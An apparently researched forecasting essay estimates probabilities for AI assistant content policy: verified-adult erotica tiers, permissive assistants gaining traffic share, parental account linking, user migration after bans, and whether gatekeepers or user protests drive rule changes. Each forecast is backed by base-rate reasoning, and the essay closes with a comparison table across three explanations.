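An opt-in tier for adults is more likely. There is about a 40% chance that an assistant with at least 5% of web visits will offer explicit erotica to users who have proved their age. The forecast comes true if such an assistant launches this publicly in at least one country, with a help page that describes the age check. Grok is currently too small to count, and Common Sense Media (2026) found in January that Grok was bad at identifying users under 18.

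The precedents are mixed on whether companies will allow adult content. Replika restored erotica for its older customers within two months, but Prodigy closed its adult boards, even though it had checked credit cards, because its owners disliked them. OpenAI already has a way for adults to prove their age, and much can change in this business in two years. The main obstacle to an adult mode is that it could embarrass OpenAI, which earns most of its money from other things.

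### A permissive assistant with a tenth of visits

The next forecast is that a mainly permissive assistant other than ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude will reach 10% of web visits in at least one month, according to Momentic's monthly figures. An assistant counts as mainly permissive if its rules let any adult create explicit fiction without special approval.

A base rate can come from the same figures. In February 2025, four of the seven assistants had less than 5% of visits: Claude, Grok, Perplexity and Copilot. Twenty months later, only Claude had passed 10%, which gives a rate of one in four. The forecast covers a slightly longer period, the 25 months from October 2026 to November 2028. If the monthly chance stays the same, the probability over 25 months is

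1 − 0.75^(25/20) ≈ 30%.

This estimate is probably too high, because Momentic's list includes only assistants that were still fairly large in 2026. If four others were equally small in February 2025 and never grew, the rate would be one in eight, and the same calculation would give about 15%.

Grok is the most likely candidate, but its visits fell by 27% in the six months to October, and its share would have to grow about fivefold. Growth that large is possible, since Claude's share grew eightfold in 20 months. But Claude was gaining a large share of coding work, and there is no sign yet of Grok making a similar gain. Halving the odds to allow for this lowers the forecast from 15% to about 8%.

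Grok would also have to remain permissive while it grew. xAI might tighten the rules before then to attract families and employers, or to settle lawsuits. If Grok has a 60% chance of staying permissive, the probability falls to about 5%. Other permissive assistants, including ones that don't exist yet, might add 2 percentage points, for a final figure of 7%.

Several of these adjustments are guesses. Without the four missing assistants, for instance, the same steps would give about 13%. Either way, the forecast probably won't come true. If it does, the most likely reason is that xAI has released a much better model, which wouldn't show that people wanted looser rules.

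### Parents, bans and borrowed features

There is a 95% probability that fewer than half of the ChatGPT accounts OpenAI identifies as teenagers' will be linked to a parent's account. OpenAI hasn't published the share, so the forecast can be judged only on a figure from the company, a court or a regulator, and lapses if none appears. On Snapchat and Discord, about 1% of young users had linked accounts, and only 37% of parents in Britain used the free broadband filters.

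Because the stricter teenage rules apply automatically, parents may feel less need to link an account. Linking also gives them limited information, since they still can't read their teenager's conversations, as Elgan (2026) points out in *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you*. The forecast could fail if OpenAI began asking for a parent's account at sign-up. It excludes accounts in places where the law requires a link.

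What users do after a ban is harder to predict. This forecast covers the next assistant or companion app with at least ten million monthly web visits that bans a lawful use it had allowed. In the third month after the ban, SimilarWeb's estimates will show that the service has kept at least 70% of its earlier daily visits and that at least one smaller service allowing the banned use has grown by 20% or more. Tumblr kept about 79% of its daily visits over a similar period after its own ban, and NovelAI attracted thousands of interested people within days of AI Dungeon introducing its filter.

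If each part has an 80% chance and the two are roughly independent, the chance of both is about 65%. A ban on the main thing people use a service for could drive away far more than 30% of them, as Pornhub's age checks in Louisiana did. The second part could also fail if people download a model and run it at home, where SimilarWeb can't count them. If no large service introduces such a ban, the forecast is void.

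There is about an 85% chance that ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude will add a feature that was already popular in a permissive assistant or a program for open-weight models. This forecast is based on iPhone features that appeared first on modified phones. It will count as correct if two established news outlets report both the launch and the earlier use, even if the company didn't copy the feature. It could fail if the leading companies' own agents start inventing features faster than hobbyists can.

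That test is fairly easy to pass, because most software features have some predecessor. A harder test is whether any of the three leaders will let ordinary customers keep all their text conversations unreadable to company staff. People who run a model at home already have this privacy, and Venice advertises privacy along with its loose rules. The chance that one of the leaders will offer it is perhaps 35%. Users value it highly, but the leaders want to investigate misuse and warn parents when teenagers are suicidal.

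### Gatekeepers and protests

The last forecast, with a probability of 85%, is that assistants' rules on lawful sexual, violent or offensive material will change more often because of gatekeepers than because of user protests. To test it, someone would list the changes that Momentic's seven assistants make to these rules in 2027 and 2028, and count how many the company or an established news outlet attributes to each cause. The forecast fails if the counts are tied.

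Timing alone would be a poor test. If gatekeepers take a relevant action about once every three months, at random, about 63% of rule changes will follow such an action within three months by coincidence (1 − e^−1 ≈ 0.63). Gatekeepers are at least that active now. Scripps News' *Lawsuits allege Musk’s Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* (2026) reports that two state attorneys general sued several of Musk's companies in November. According to *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026), a European Union ban on nudification tools took effect in early December.

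Users complain too. Gizmodo obtained complaints about Grok that customers had sent to the Federal Trade Commission, which handles consumer protection. The title of its article, *'I Want Everything Completely Uncensored'* (Novak, 2026), quotes one of them, and another mentions "a mass cancellation". These are individual complaints, so they don't show how many people cancelled.

Pressure from payment companies led to the new rules at Steam, Itch.io and Civitai, while pressure from lawsuits and lawmakers led to Character.AI's. Protests had more influence when companies loosened rules again, as Replika did. The forecast could therefore be wrong if most changes in the next two years make assistants more permissive, especially if companies say they are responding to complaints about needless refusals.

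### Where the three explanations disagree

The table compares these probabilities with what a person might give who was convinced by just one of the three explanations of internet history.

| Forecast | Probability | Users prefer moderation | Openness drives new uses | Gatekeepers set the limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader restricts erotica by default | 92% | 97% | 85% | 93% |
| Large assistant offers a verified-adult tier | 40% | 35% | 55% | 30% |
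| Permissive assistant reaches 10% of visits | 7% | 3% | 15% | 5% |
| Parents link fewer than half of teenage accounts | 95% | 88% | 97% | 95% |
| Most users stay after a ban and a rival grows | 65% | 75% | 55% | 65% |
| Leaders add a feature from permissive tools | 85% | 80% | 95% | 80% |
| Gatekeepers cause more rule changes than protests | 85% | 75% | 75% | 95% |

Most of the differences are small because the explanations overlap. For example, someone who thinks users prefer moderation can still expect OpenAI to offer erotica to the minority who want it.

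A permissive assistant reaching 10% of visits would be the most informative result, because it is five times as likely under the openness claim (15%) as under the moderation claim (3%). We would learn very little if it didn't happen, since that is likely under both claims (85% and 97%). The adult tier is a better test in practice because a launch and no launch are both plausible, but even a launch would be less than twice as likely under the openness claim as under the gatekeeper explanation.

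### Restrictions on dangerous abilities

History is almost no guide to how long companies will restrict help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. The older services never faced this problem. The precedents within AI are very recent, such as Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to hold back Mythos Preview. Momentic notes that Google initially limited two versions of Gemini 4 to cybersecurity defenders and partners that autumn.

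These restrictions might last only until defenders have repaired the flaws the models can find, or they might become stricter with every new model. A serious attack could change the rules within days, and so could a rival's release of an equally capable model without restrictions. There is no base rate for either event, so none of the seven forecasts covers dangerous abilities, and changes to the rules about those abilities don't count when judging whether a forecast came true.

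They could still affect the results. If companies start checking the identity of people who want help with security work, they could use the same check to confirm that customers are adults, which would make an adult tier cheaper to offer. If governments instead respond to an attack by restricting open weights, many permissive services would lose their source of new models.
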